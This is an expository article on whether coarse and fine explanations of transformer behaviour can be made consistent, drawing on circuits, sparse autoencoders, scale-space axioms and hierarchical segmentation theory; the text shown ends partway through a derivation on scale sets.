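# Consistency between coarse and fine explanations of AI behaviour

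## What are coarse and fine explanations of the same computation?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the internal parts of a neural network produce its behaviour. A researcher picks a behaviour, such as completing a repeated phrase, and looks for the parts that produce it. The network itself doesn't determine what counts as a part, so one researcher may divide it into a few hundred large blocks and another into several hundred thousand neurons, while a third works with learned directions that don't correspond to any single component. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that this variety makes results about the same behaviour hard to compare. It also raises the logical question of what should hold between a coarse explanation and a fine one if both are about the same computation.

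### How the parts of a transformer combine

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers containing attention heads and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) blocks. An attention head moves information between positions. It computes a weight for each position it can draw on, and adds a weighted mixture of information from those positions to the vector at the current position. An MLP block works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. The entries between the two matrix multiplications are called neurons.

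Neither kind of component overwrites the vector; each adds its output to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream, and speak of components "reading" from it and "writing" to it. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the stream after L layers is

h(L) = h(0) + a(1) + m(1) + … + a(L) + m(L)

where h(0) is the token's starting vector, a(k) the output of the attention heads in layer k, and m(k) the output of its MLP block. The attention term splits further. The usual presentation stacks the results of all heads and multiplies them by one large matrix, and Elhage and colleagues show that this equals a sum with one term per head. The output of an MLP block is likewise a constant plus one term per neuron, namely the neuron's activation times a fixed vector.

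So far, coarse and fine descriptions can't conflict, because the neurons' terms add up to their block's term. Conflict becomes possible once a researcher claims that only some of the terms matter for a behaviour.

### Circuits and their tests

Such a claim usually describes a circuit. The network can be treated as a graph whose nodes are its parts, with an edge from each part to any later part that takes in its output. A circuit is a small subgraph claimed to produce one behaviour.

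The simplest test is ablation, in which the researcher sets a part's activation to zero, or to its average over many inputs, and checks whether the behaviour persists. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain that this test is imprecise. A model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome" has to handle the English language, the form of a factual statement and the identity of the landmark, and an ablation may damage any of them. To isolate the landmark's identity, the researcher can use patching instead. They run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save the activations, then run it on the Colosseum sentence while overwriting one component's activation with the saved one. If the output shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", that component carries information about the landmark.

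Patching misses whatever the two prompts share. For this reason, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) prefers mean ablation, which gave much more complete circuits, even though good scores were easier to get with patching.

Patching can also be done in two directions. Putting corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether a part is necessary, and putting clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient. If either of two heads is enough to produce the answer, corrupting one changes nothing, but corrupting both destroys the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda interpret the "backup heads" that researchers have found in real models, which become active when another head fails, as roughly this case. It makes coarse and fine explanations harder to compare, because accurate measurements show that a coarse unit containing both heads is necessary but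 that neither head is necessary on its own.

To grade a whole circuit, researchers patch everything outside it and ask how much of the behaviour remains. This is its faithfulness. *Who Wins the Conflict?* (2026), a paper on language models that process audio, gives the usual formula:

faithfulness = (G(circuit) − G(counterfactual)) / (G(clean) − G(counterfactual))

Here G is a score for the behaviour, "clean" is the normal run, "counterfactual" is the run on the altered prompt, and "circuit" is the run in which only the circuit keeps its clean activations. If the score is 4 on the clean run, −2 on the counterfactual and 2.5 for the circuit, faithfulness is 4.5/6, or 0.75. Barez and colleagues say a typical circuit accounts for 60–80% of the variance in behaviour, and note that it is rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient all at once. Faithfulness also depends on how it is tested. *Transformer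 Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) argues that different ways of ablating define different best circuits, so two circuits at different levels are comparable only if the same kind of ablation was used for both.

### Sparse autoencoders

Neurons look like the natural finest unit, but many of them respond to several unrelated concepts. The common explanation is superposition: the network represents more features than its vectors have dimensions, so the features have to be directions that are not all perpendicular to each other. (For large language models Barez and colleagues still class this as a hypothesis.) A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is an attempt to recover those directions. Researchers collect activation vectors x from one site in the network and train an encoder and a decoder on them. In a lightly simplified version of the notation that Leask, Bussmann and colleagues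 (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, use, these are

f = σ(E x + b)

x̂ = D f + c

E and D are matrices, b and c are constant vectors, and σ is a function whose outputs are never negative and often zero. Each entry of f is the activation of one latent, and the matching column of D is that latent's direction. Training rewards a close match between x̂ and x and penalises activity in f. The trained model therefore approximates a dense vector as a weighted sum of directions, with only a few of the thousands of latents active.

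The construction produces latents without labels. A person or a program adds a label, such as "French text", afterwards by looking at the inputs on which the latent is active. Because x̂ only approximates x, the sum over latents has an error that the sums over heads and neurons do not have.

### Four meanings of "level"

Researchers use "level" for at least four things, and a result about one of them need not carry over to the others.

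The most familiar difference between coarse and fine explanations is the size of their units. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) extracts circuits for the same six tasks from the same models, using units of two sizes. The models have between 234 and 1,188 units when divided into attention heads and whole MLP blocks, and between 229,376 and 350,208 when divided into MLP neurons. The finer division leaves out the attention heads, which contain no MLP neurons.

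Changing an SAE's dictionary size, the number of latents it has, changes the number of units but not their kind. Leask and colleagues compare eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents. As the dictionary grows, several narrower latents may replace a single broader one, a change researchers call feature splitting.

A circuit can also be a set of nodes or a set of specific edges. Li and Subramani select nodes and include the connections between them. An edge-level circuit is a stronger claim, because the same nodes can be connected in many ways. Suppose head A affects the output only through head B in one model, while in another A affects the output directly and B receives A's signal and amplifies it. Patching A and B as nodes doesn't distinguish the two cases. Distinguishing them requires path patching, which changes only what one component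 passes to one other component.

The last step is from network parts to an algorithm, a sequence of operations that a person could write down without mentioning the network. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, connect this with vision scientist David Marr's "algorithmic level", which leaves out the details of the hardware.

Continuing a repeated sequence shows how much coarse and fine explanations differ. Given the tokens A B C A B, a language model should continue with C. Elhage and colleagues worked out how a two-layer transformer without MLP blocks does this. At the component level, the explanation consists of two attention heads. A head in the first layer adds information to each position about the token before it. A head in the second layer, called the induction head, then finds the position whose preceding token matches the current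 one. At the second B, it finds the position of C and raises the probability of C.

The edge-level explanation includes how the first head's output enters the second. An attention head computes a query from the current position, and a key and a value from each position it might draw on. The match between query and key determines how much of that position's value the head moves. In this circuit, the first head's output enters through the keys. If it entered through the values instead, it would change what the second head moves but not which positions it attends to, and the two heads would no longer do induction.

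This small model has no MLP neurons, so it has no neuron-level explanation. In larger models, such an explanation would list the MLP neurons that contribute. Barez and colleagues describe SAEs trained on attention outputs whose latents form families for recurring patterns, some of which correspond to the behaviour of induction heads. In a hypothetical explanation using latents, a latent for "the previous token was B" is active at C and activates a latent for "C comes next" at the end of the sequence. A larger dictionary might have one such latent for repeated names and another for repeated computer code.

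The induction algorithm finds an earlier occurrence of the current token, takes the token after it, and predicts that token again. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) writes this rule as [A][B] … [A] → [B]. The rule doesn't specify the implementation. Elhage and colleagues mention a second way to build an induction head that works in models that keep position information in the residual stream. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that algorithms can stay fairly constant across training and model size while the components that carry them out change.

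The compact statement can also hide structure. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* that language models have two sets of induction heads, one that copies single tokens and one that copies whole words or concepts. When they ablated the token-level heads, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have copied word for word. Someone who knew only that "the model copies repeated text" would not have predicted this.

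### Partitions and covers

Whether one explanation can fit inside another depends first on how each one divides the model. A partition puts every part in exactly one group. Attention heads and MLP blocks partition a transformer's components, and neurons partition each MLP block, so each neuron belongs to exactly one block. These two divisions nest by construction. The circuits may still not nest, because a neuron-level circuit may include neurons from a block that the component-level circuit leaves out.

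Latents together account for most of an activation vector, but their directions can overlap. If two latents have directions of length 1 with a cosine of 0.3 between them, subtracting 10 units along the first also reduces the measurement along the second by 3 units. Latents also do not generally belong to single components. An SAE trained on the residual stream describes the sum of everything that earlier components have written, and one of its latents may draw on a dozen of them. Latents belong to a single component only when the SAE is trained on that component's output.

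Overlap appears between dictionaries too. Leask and colleagues imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE could learn six latents, one for each colour and each shape. A larger one might learn nine, one for each combination, because training penalises activity and a blue square would then need one active latent instead of two. The "blue square" latent belongs equally to two parents, "blue" and "square", yet the two dictionaries don't contradict each other. A condition that makes sense for components may therefore need rewording before it can apply to latents.

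### Four candidate conditions

Hu and colleagues argue that researchers should treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis, and use evidence from neighbouring levels to test it. That requires some idea of what agreement between levels would look like. There are four candidates:

- Nesting: every fine unit lies wholly inside one coarse unit.
- Non-creation: coarsening may remove structure but never adds any.
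- Stable boundaries: every boundary between coarse units is already a boundary, in the same place, at all finer levels.
- Interventional agreement: explanations at two levels predict compatible results for matching interventions, a requirement that the theory of causal abstraction makes exact.

The first three conditions concern how the divisions fit together, and only the last is about what the network does when someone changes it. An explanation could satisfy some of the conditions and fail others.

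People who use explanations depend on these conditions, often without stating them. For example, someone who wants to correct one fact in a language model may edit a whole weight matrix in an MLP block because they think the block stores that fact. Li and Subramani warn that such an edit may affect other behaviours if the same matrix supports many tasks. They think this worry applies less directly to methods that modify directions within activation space.

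A monitor can also miss inputs it was meant to catch. Leask and colleagues describe a case in which a single latent for base64, a way of encoding data as text, became three in a larger SAE: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ASCII characters. If an operator wants an alarm whenever a model processes base64, but attaches it to the letters latent under the label "base64", the alarm won't go off on inputs where only the other two are active.

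## What do the scale-space axioms require, and do they carry over to networks?

The idea that coarsening may remove structure but never add any comes from computer vision. An image shows different features at every level of blur, and in the early 1980s researchers wanted a principled way to relate these descriptions to each other. The result was scale-space theory, which has exact axioms and proofs of what follows from them. (Researchers in Japan had set out axioms as early as 1959, according to *A Unified Theory of Image Scaling* (2026), but Western researchers only rediscovered them two decades later.)

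### A signal at every scale

Take a one-dimensional signal f, such as the brightness along one row of an image. Its peaks and valleys, or local extrema, are a natural summary of its shape, but a raw signal has a great many of them and most may be noise. Smoothing replaces each value with a weighted average of the values around it, which removes small wiggles. How many extrema survive depends on the width of the average. Witkin (1983), in *Scale-Space Filtering*, argued that there is rarely a sound basis for choosing one width, and proposed keeping them all. The smoothed signal is

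L(x, t) = ∫ g(u, t) f(x − u) du, where g(u, t) = e^(−u²/2t) / √(2πt)

The weighting function g, called the kernel, is a Gaussian bell curve. Its variance t is the scale parameter, and L(x, 0) is the raw signal f. L solves the heat equation, ∂L/∂t = ½ ∂²L/∂x², so smoothing a signal is like letting heat spread along a rod whose starting temperature is f.

Witkin marked the signal's inflection points at every scale. On a plot with position running across and scale increasing upwards, they form arches. As smoothing increases, the two sides of an arch approach each other and meet at the top, where both inflection points vanish. Smoothing never creates new inflection points, so an analyst can trace every one in a smoothed signal down to one in the raw signal.

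*The Structure of Images* (Koenderink, 1984) made this a requirement and extended it to two-dimensional images. Any feature at a coarse resolution must have a "cause" at a finer one. The cause need not be unique, and fine features may disappear at the coarse level. Koenderink called the requirement causality, but "non-creation" is a less confusing name because the requirement has nothing to do with interventions.

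### The axioms, and which of them force the Gaussian

Write S(t) for the operation that smooths a signal by an amount t. The main axioms are:

- Linearity: S(t)(af + bh) = a S(t)f + b S(t)h, for any signals f and h and numbers a and b.
- Shift invariance: moving the signal and then smoothing it gives the same result as smoothing it and then moving it. Together with linearity, this means that the same weights apply at every position.
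- The semigroup rule: S(s)S(t) = S(s + t). Smoothing by t and then by s is the same as smoothing once by s + t.
- Non-creation of local extrema: if t > s, then S(t)f has no more local extrema than S(s)f.
- Scale invariance: the kernels for different t are stretched copies of a single shape, so no size is special.

Lindeberg showed in *Scale-Space for Discrete Signals* that, for continuous one-dimensional signals, the first four axioms force the kernel to be Gaussian, provided that it is also symmetric, has weights that sum to one, and meets a mild technical condition. Scale invariance then follows without being assumed. For signals sampled at whole-number positions, the same argument gives a discrete relative of the Gaussian, with weights e^(−t) Iₙ(t), where Iₙ is a modified Bessel function.

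Replacing non-creation with scale invariance does not single out the Gaussian. Lindeberg's *Scale-space* (1996) reviews work showing that it leaves a family of kernels with Fourier transforms of the form e^(−t|ω|^p). Kernels that are also probability distributions have p between 0 and 2, and *A Unified Theory of Image Scaling* adds that only p = 2, the Gaussian, has finite variance. With p = 1 the kernel is the Cauchy distribution, which *A Multiple Parameter Linear Scale-Space for one dimensional Signal Classification* (2023) gives as one of the alternatives. Since the Cauchy kernel meets all the other conditions of Lindeberg's theorem, it must violate non-creation by adding extrema to some signals.

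Even simple averaging can add extrema. Lindeberg takes the signal (2, −3, 2), with zeros on both sides, and averages each value with its two neighbours using equal weights. The result is (2/3, −1/3, 1/3, −1/3, 2/3), which has five extrema where the original had three. The weights (1/4, 1/2, 1/4) give (0.5, 0.25, −0.5, 0.25, 0.5), which still has three. He proves that averaging with positive weights (a, b, c) never adds extrema if and only if b² ≥ 4ac.

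He also found a problem with the common shortcut of taking the weights from the Gaussian curve at whole-number positions. Each smoothed version has no more extrema than the raw signal, as the axiom requires, but a coarser version can have more extrema than a finer one. Going from t₁ to a larger t₂ is safe for all signals only if t₁ is zero or t₂/t₁ is an odd whole number, which allows a step from 1 to 3 but not from 1 to 2. The sampled weights don't obey the semigroup rule, and without that rule, two coarse levels can be inconsistent with each other even when each is consistent with the original.

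### Tracing a coarse peak to its source

Non-creation limits the number of extrema but not their position. Smoothing the signal (0, 4, 2, 5, 0) with the weights (1/4, 1/2, 1/4), again with zeros beyond both ends, gives (1, 2.5, 3.25, 3, 1.25). The third value, for example, is 4/4 + 2/2 + 5/4 = 3.25. Two peaks have become one, which is consistent with the axiom, but the remaining peak is in the third position, where the original signal has a valley.

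Someone who matched features by position would conclude that the coarse peak is a version of the valley. Smaller amounts of smoothing reveal where it came from:

| Weights | Smoothed signal | Position of peaks |
|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 4, 2, 5, 0) | 2 and 4 |
| (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) | (0.4, 3.4, 2.5, 4.2, 0.5) | 2 and 4 |
| (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) | (0.8, 2.8, 3, 3.4, 1) | 4 |
| (0.25, 0.5, 0.25) | (1, 2.5, 3.25, 3, 1.25) | 3 |

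The left peak merges with the valley and disappears. The right peak then moves into the middle, so the coarse peak comes from the 5.

Witkin handled this drift by assuming that extrema on one continuous path through the scales come from a single underlying event, and that the event's true location is where the path reaches the raw signal. An analyst can therefore use a coarse scale to decide which features matter and a fine scale to locate them. He organized the intervals between extrema into a tree, in which an interval typically splits into three as smoothing decreases. The tree could usually reproduce people's spontaneous descriptions of a signal. It also generated many descriptions that matched nothing people saw, though all were consistent across scales. To choose among them, he had to add a preference for intervals that persist over a wide range of scales.

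### Two dimensions

In images the axiom fails as stated. Lindeberg describes a counterexample by Lifshitz and Pizer, in which brightness is the height of a landscape. Two broad hills, one higher than the other, stand on either side of a deep valley. A narrow ridge climbs steadily from the top of the lower hill to the top of the higher one, so the lower top is not a local maximum. Blurring wears the ridge down much faster than the hills, and the lower top eventually becomes a new local maximum.

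This example shows that blurring can increase the number of extrema, contrary to what Koenderink had written. Changing the kernel wouldn't prevent this, since Lindeberg notes that every non-trivial kernel in two dimensions increases the number of extrema in some image.

Gaussian smoothing in two dimensions does satisfy a condition called non-enhancement, which means that as t increases, the value at a local maximum never rises and the value at a local minimum never falls. The lower hill meets this condition because its top sinks throughout and becomes a peak only when the ridge has sunk further. *Discrete approximations of Gaussian smoothing and Gaussian derivatives* (2023) gives the current position: Gaussian smoothing never increases the number of extrema in one dimension and never enhances them in any number of dimensions. For continuous images, non-enhancement and the semigroup rule again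 lead to the Gaussian. On a pixel grid, they leave one choice open, which is how much weight to give diagonal neighbours.

In Lindeberg's view, the counterexample shows a fault in counting extrema, not in the smoothing. The ridge is a fine detail and ought to disappear before the hills do. Chen and Edelsbrunner (2011), in *Diffusion Runs Low on Persistence Fast*, improved the measure by weighting each extremum by its persistence, which is roughly how far it stands out from its surroundings. They proved that the total weight, suitably summed, is at most a constant divided by t. New extrema may still appear, but the limit on how prominent they can be shrinks as t grows.

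### What a network has in place of each axiom

Shift invariance has no meaning for neurons because their order is arbitrary. An MLP block's output is a sum with one term per neuron, so shuffling the neurons together with their weights doesn't change the function the network computes. But it can change the number of peaks in the activations. Reordering (0, 4, 2, 5, 0) as (0, 2, 4, 5, 0), for example, reduces the number of peaks from two to one. Token positions and image pixels do have an order, but they belong to the input.

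A researcher could define neighbours among a network's units by linking them in a graph. *Image Scale-Space from the Heat Kernel* (Zhang and Hancock) does this for pixels. It bases the strength of each link on how close two pixels are in brightness and position, and lets heat flow along the links. *Graph scale-space theory for distributed peak and pit identification* (Loukas, Cattani and colleagues, 2015) extends the theory to graphs to find peaks and pits in the readings of sensor networks. Some of the axioms still hold on graphs. Letting heat flow for time t and then for time s gives the same result as letting it flow for time s + t, and a node that is hotter than all its neighbours can only cool.

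For neurons, though, the researcher has to choose the links. They might link neurons that are often active together, or neurons whose output vectors are similar. The two graphs would generally have different peaks, and nothing in scale-space theory favours either. The uniqueness theorems also assume that the same weights apply everywhere, so they don't single out one correct way to coarsen a network. At most, the remaining axioms can serve as checks on a coarsening chosen for other reasons.

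Linearity holds for adding up contributions, since the neurons' terms sum to their block's term. It fails when a researcher selects units. Suppose they keep any unit that contributes at least 1 to a behaviour's score. A unit that contributes 0.6 to each of two behaviours is in neither circuit, but it contributes 1.2 to the combined score, so it is in the circuit for that score. SAE latents aren't linear either, because the encoder applies a nonlinear function.

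The semigroup rule has a clearer counterpart: coarsening in two steps should give the same result as coarsening in one. Grouping neurons into blocks and blocks into layers passes this test, because it puts each neuron in the same layer as grouping neurons into layers directly. Rules for deciding which groups belong to a circuit can fail it. Imagine a layer of nine neurons in three groups of three, and a circuit that contains two neurons from the first group, two from the second and none from the third. The rule is to keep a group if more than half of its members are in the circuit. In two steps, the first two groups survive, and since two groups out of three is a majority, so does the layer. In one step, four neurons out of nine is not a majority, and the layer drops out. A rule that keeps a group if any of its members is in the circuit gives the same answer both ways. (If each step is only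 approximate, its errors may also build up.)

Researchers usually extract each circuit, or train each SAE, directly on the network rather than coarsening in steps. As with the sampled Gaussian, two coarse levels may then be inconsistent with each other even if each is correctly related to the original. Two circuits that both score well on faithfulness could therefore still disagree, so a researcher who cares about their agreement has to test it separately.

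Non-creation carries over best, provided it isn't defined by counting. There are almost always fewer coarse units than fine ones, so a falling count isn't evidence that the axiom holds. Koenderink's wording is more useful because it doesn't require the units to have an order or a distance between them. For circuits, it means that every coarse unit must have fine support. If a component-level circuit includes an MLP block, the neuron-level circuit for the same behaviour should include at least some of that block's neurons. Extra neurons from a block outside the component-level circuit violate nesting but not non-creation.

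Taken literally, this requirement is very easy to meet. If a block has 3,072 neurons and someone picks 1% of all neurons at random, the chance that none of the block's neurons is picked is about 0.99^3072, or less than one in a trillion. A serious test would have to check whether the neurons selected in the block account for its effect, or at least whether there are more of them than chance would produce.

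The two hills show why the demand should not be applied too strictly. The lower hill was there in the fine image, but the test for a local maximum missed it. Backup heads can cause the same kind of mistake. Suppose a coarse unit contains two heads that can stand in for each other. A researcher who looked for the unit's fine support by ablating one head at a time would find none, and might conclude that coarsening had created new structure. Ablating both heads together would reveal the support.

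Tracing also has a counterpart in networks. To match a latent in a small SAE with latents in a much larger one, a researcher might compare their directions or their labels, but this can go wrong in the same way as matching peaks by position. Following the latent through intermediate dictionary sizes is closer to what Witkin did. The dictionaries that Leask and colleagues compared differ in size by a factor of up to 128, which leaves room for six intermediate sizes if each is double the last. The architecture provides no such steps between a neuron and a whole MLP block. Latents from separately trained SAEs also don't lie on a continuous path, so even with many sizes, researchers have to assume that a latent in one SAE is the same as a latent in the next.

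It is hard to find a counterpart to scale invariance in a network. In vision, scale invariance has a physical basis, because the same object can appear at any size depending on its distance. In a network, the designers chose the sizes of the neurons, heads and blocks. One dictionary can be twice as large as another, but no known operation on a network turns the latents of the smaller one into those of the larger.

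### Blur integrated gradients

At least one paper, *Attribution in Scale and Space* (Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan, 2020), applies scale-space theory directly to explaining AI behaviour. It deals with attribution, which divides a network's output score among the pixels of its input. It builds on an existing method called integrated gradients, which changes an uninformative "baseline" image, such as a black one, into the real image in small steps along a straight line. At each step, the method measures how strongly the score responds to each pixel and credits the pixel accordingly.

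They objected to the intermediate images. An attribution method treats a change in the score as the effect of losing something in the image. If the altered image contains features that the original lacks, those may be changing the score instead. A random-noise baseline adds peaks to the intermediate images, and in one example the method highlighted spots outside the starfish it was supposed to explain. A black baseline adds no extrema, but it can enhance them. For example, halving the intensity of the signal x² + 1 lowers its minimum from 1 to 0.5.

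Blur integrated gradients uses blurred copies of the input image instead. The path starts from a copy so blurred that it carries no information and ends at the original. If F is the network's score and L(x, y, α) is the image at blur level α, the credit for a pixel is

∫ (∂F/∂L) (∂L/∂α) dα, from α = ∞ to α = 0

The first factor is how much the score responds to a change in the pixel, and the second is how much the pixel changes as the image sharpens slightly. In practice, a computer replaces the integral with a sum over a finite number of blur levels. The credits of all the pixels add up to the difference between the score for the original and the score for the most blurred copy. Because each term in the sum belongs to one blur level, the sum also shows which scale the network's evidence comes from.

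Xu and colleagues say that such a path provably adds no information, which is too strong if "information" means extrema, because blurring can create new ones in two dimensions. They also define the path with sampled Gaussian weights, which can break the axiom between two blurred copies even in one dimension. The theory supports only the claim that existing extrema are not enhanced along the path, and this holds exactly only for continuous images or suitably chosen discrete weights.

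For an image classifier, the method gave most of the credit for "steel arch bridge" to blur widths between 6 and 3 pixels, and most of the credit for "Maltese dog" to widths below 3. Bridges and dogs fill about the same share of the frame in these photographs, so object size alone doesn't explain the difference. The network apparently relies on fine detail to tell dog breeds apart. For an audio classifier, the method attributed "violin" mainly to high frequencies and "music" mainly to low ones in the same recordings.

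The evidence that the explanations themselves are better is mixed. To check whether the intermediate images looked natural, Xu and colleagues took 50 images from each of 100 classes and recorded the last wrong label before the network settled on the right one. The average distance between the two labels in WordNet, a hierarchy of concepts, was 8.59 for the blurred path and 9.17 for the path from random noise, which is a small gain. They also used 9,684 ImageNet photographs to score how well each method ranked pixels inside a human-drawn box above those outside it. Out of a perfect score of 1, blur integrated gradients got 0.738 and the version with a black baseline got 0.710, but GradCAM and XRAI did better, with 0.742 and 0.836. On 141 retinal images, blur integrated gradients scored highest by this measure, with 0.831 against 0.828 for the runner-up, but on F1, another measure of overlap,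 it scored below all three versions of ordinary integrated gradients. A method does well on the photograph and retinal tests by highlighting the region a person would mark, which may not be the region the network used.

Scale in this method means how much the input is blurred, whereas the granularity of a circuit depends on how someone divides the network. The method can show that a classifier needs fine detail to recognise a Maltese dog, but it can't show whether a component-level and a neuron-level account of that recognition agree. Xu and colleagues note that their axioms depend on the geometry of the input, and that the input in language tasks has no such geometry.

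More recent work has applied the axioms only to ordered data. *Generalizing Multi-Scale Time-Series Modeling with a Single Operator* (2026) adopts a discrete version, including the semigroup rule and non-enhancement, for models that process time series at several scales, and *A Unified Theory of Image Scaling* draws on scale space for resizing images. Neither paper proposes a method of explanation, and nobody seems to have applied the axioms to circuits or SAE latents yet.

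## What does hierarchical segmentation theory require?

Several scale-space axioms require units with an order or a distance between them, and neurons have neither. Hierarchical segmentation, another branch of computer vision, requires less structure. It divides a set of elements, usually the pixels of an image, into groups at many levels of detail. The conditions on these levels depend only on which elements share a group, so they also make sense for neurons and attention heads. They are stricter than scale-space theory in one respect, because a boundary between groups must stay in place until it disappears, whereas a peak in scale-space theory may drift as smoothing increases.

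### Refinement and strong causality

One partition refines another if each of its groups lies inside a single group of the other. For example, the partition {a}, {b}, {c, d} refines {a, b}, {c, d}. The partition {a}, {b, c}, {d} doesn't, because {b, c} lies inside neither {a, b} nor {c, d}.

Arbeláez, in *Boundary Extraction in Natural Images Using Ultrametric Contour Maps*, sets out what makes a segmentation procedure hierarchical. The procedure takes a starting partition P₀ and a scale parameter λ, and returns a partition P(λ) such that:

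- P(λ) is just P₀ whenever λ ≤ 0.
- Above some finite value of λ, P(λ) is a single group containing everything.
- If λ ≤ λ′, then P(λ) refines P(λ′).

The first two conditions only fix the ends of the range, and the third is nesting. Arbeláez also states nesting in terms of boundaries. If K(λ) is the set of boundaries at scale λ, then K(λ) must contain K(λ′) whenever λ ≤ λ′. This version, known as strong causality, is the stable-boundaries condition.

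For elements without positions, "a boundary between x and y" can mean that x and y are in different groups. Nesting and stable boundaries are then the same condition. If every fine group lies inside a coarse one, two elements that are in different groups at the coarse level must also be in different groups at the fine level, and the converse also holds. Non-creation is also equivalent to them when applied to boundaries, because strong causality forbids a coarse boundary with no fine counterpart. So three of the four candidate conditions reduce to one, but only when both levels are partitions of the same elements. SAE latents overlap, so for them the conditions can still differ.

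### Saliency and the ultrametric inequality

Under strong causality, a boundary that disappears at one scale never reappears at a coarser scale, so the scale at which it disappears determines which levels contain it. Arbeláez calls this scale the boundary's saliency. A contour map that draws every boundary with its saliency stores every level, because keeping only the boundaries whose saliency is above λ recovers the partition P(λ).

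The same information can be written as a distance. Let Υ(x, y) be the smallest λ at which x and y share a group. For any three elements,

Υ(x, y) ≤ max{Υ(x, z), Υ(z, y)}

This is the ultrametric inequality, which is stronger than the triangle inequality because it has a maximum instead of a sum. It holds because, at the larger of the two scales on the right, x and y each share a group with z, so all three are in the same group. Conversely, grouping elements whose ultrametric distance is at most λ gives a nested family of partitions as λ varies. Serra and Kiran (2012), in *Climbing on Pyramids*, credit the link between hierarchies and ultrametrics to J.P. Benzécri, whose work grew out of the classification of objects.

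Ordinary distances rarely satisfy the inequality. Any three distinct points on a line break it, because the outer two are farther apart than either is from the middle one. Measurements of how similar a network's units are to each other are therefore unlikely to form a hierarchy on their own, so a clustering method has to impose one.

### Inversions

The usual way to impose a hierarchy is to merge groups one pair at a time. Each step joins the two least dissimilar groups and records their dissimilarity as the new group's scale. The groups always nest, but the recorded scales can be out of order. Arbeláez describes a case where a region R lies inside R′ but has a larger scale than R′.

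Three points in a plane are enough to give a group a smaller scale than a group inside it. Suppose A is at (0, 0), B is at (2, 0) and C is at (1, 1.8), and the dissimilarity of two groups is the distance between their centres. A and B merge first, because they are 2 apart and C is about 2.06 from each of them. Their merged centre is (1, 0), which is only 1.8 from C, so the pair gets a scale of 2 and the triple a scale of 1.8. By these scales, at λ = 1.9 A and B have each joined C but haven't joined each other, which is impossible in a partition.

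Arbeláez gives a test that rules this out. Whenever the method merges the closest pair Rᵢ and Rⱼ, the merged group must be at least as far from each neighbour R as the pair were from each other:

δ(Rᵢ, Rⱼ) ≤ δ(Rᵢ ∪ Rⱼ, R)

Average contrast along the shared boundary passes because the merged group's contrast with R is an average of earlier contrasts, none of which was below the minimum. Distance between centres fails, as the triangle shows, so clustering neurons this way could produce a tidy tree whose heights don't work as a granularity setting.

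### A setting that only looks like a scale

Some methods have a parameter that sounds like a scale but doesn't produce nested levels at all. Guimarães, Cousty and colleagues (2012), in *An Efficient Hierarchical Graph Based Image Segmentation*, examined a popular method by Felzenszwalb and Huttenlocher. It merges neighbouring regions X and Y if the difference across their boundary is no greater than

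min{Int(X) + k/|X|, Int(Y) + k/|Y|}

where Int measures the variation already inside a region and |X| is its number of pixels. Raising k makes any given merge easier, so one would expect fewer regions. On one photograph, however, raising k increased the number of regions from 8 to 14. A likely reason is that an early merge produces a bigger region, whose allowance k/|X| is smaller, so it can block merges that would otherwise have happened later. In another example the boundaries moved as k changed. Guimarães and colleagues treat these as violations of two separate principles, one about new boundaries and one about their location.

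Their repair keeps the merging criterion but changes what the algorithm stores. They link the pixels into a tree and compute, for each link, the scale at which the regions on either side of it should join. Any threshold on these scales gives a partition, and the partitions must nest because they all come from the same set of scales. Computing the whole hierarchy for a 321 × 481 image took 2.7 seconds, against 1.3 seconds for a single segmentation by the original method. They judged the results by eye and said that firm conclusions would need quantitative tests.

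An SAE's dictionary size is the same kind of setting as k, because the definition of an SAE doesn't require the latents of a larger dictionary to subdivide those of a smaller one.

### A price for each group

Scale-sets theory, which Laurent Guigues and colleagues developed for images, gives conditions under which a parameter really does behave like a scale. Pruvot and Brun (2007), in *Hierarchy Construction Schemes within the Scale Set Framework*, restate it concisely. Each partition P has an energy

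E(P) = D(P) + λC(P)

where D is the misfit between the partition and the data, C is the partition's complexity, and λ is the price of complexity. (Sparse coding, which underlies SAEs, has costs of the same form.) A low price favours many small groups and a high price favours a few large ones. The best partitions get steadily coarser as λ increases, without any boundary moving or returning, if three conditions hold:

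- D and C are both sums with one term per group.
- C is subadditive: for any two neighbouring groups, C(R ∪ R′) < C(R) + C(R′), so merging them always reduces complexity.
- The choice is limited to partitions whose groups all come from one fixed tree.

The argument is short. Suppose that at price λ, keeping a group S whole costs no more than dividing it into some collection π of smaller groups from the tree:

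D(S) + λC(S) ≤ D(π) + λC(π)

Raising λ to μ adds (μ − λ)C(S) to the left side and (μ − λ)C(π) to the right. Subadditivity makes C(S) smaller than C(π), so the inequality still holds. Therefore, if keeping a group whole is better than splitting it at λ, it is also better at every higher value.

Pruvot and Brun note that C needs no condition if D never falls when groups merge. Squared error around each group's mean has this property, because one mean can't fit two groups better than separate means.

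Take the values 0, 1, 5 and 6, with D as squared error and C as the number of groups. Four single values have D = 0. Joining 0 and 1 gives a mean of 0.5 and a squared error of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, and it saves one group, so it pays once λ reaches 0.5. The same is true of 5 and 6. Joining the two pairs gives a mean of 3 and a squared error of 9 + 4 + 4 + 9 = 26. The pairs together had D = 1, so the last merge pays once λ reaches 25. Pruvot and Brun call these thresholds scales of appearance. In general,

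λ⁺(R) = [D(R) − ΣD(Sᵢ)] / [ΣC(Sᵢ) − C(R)]

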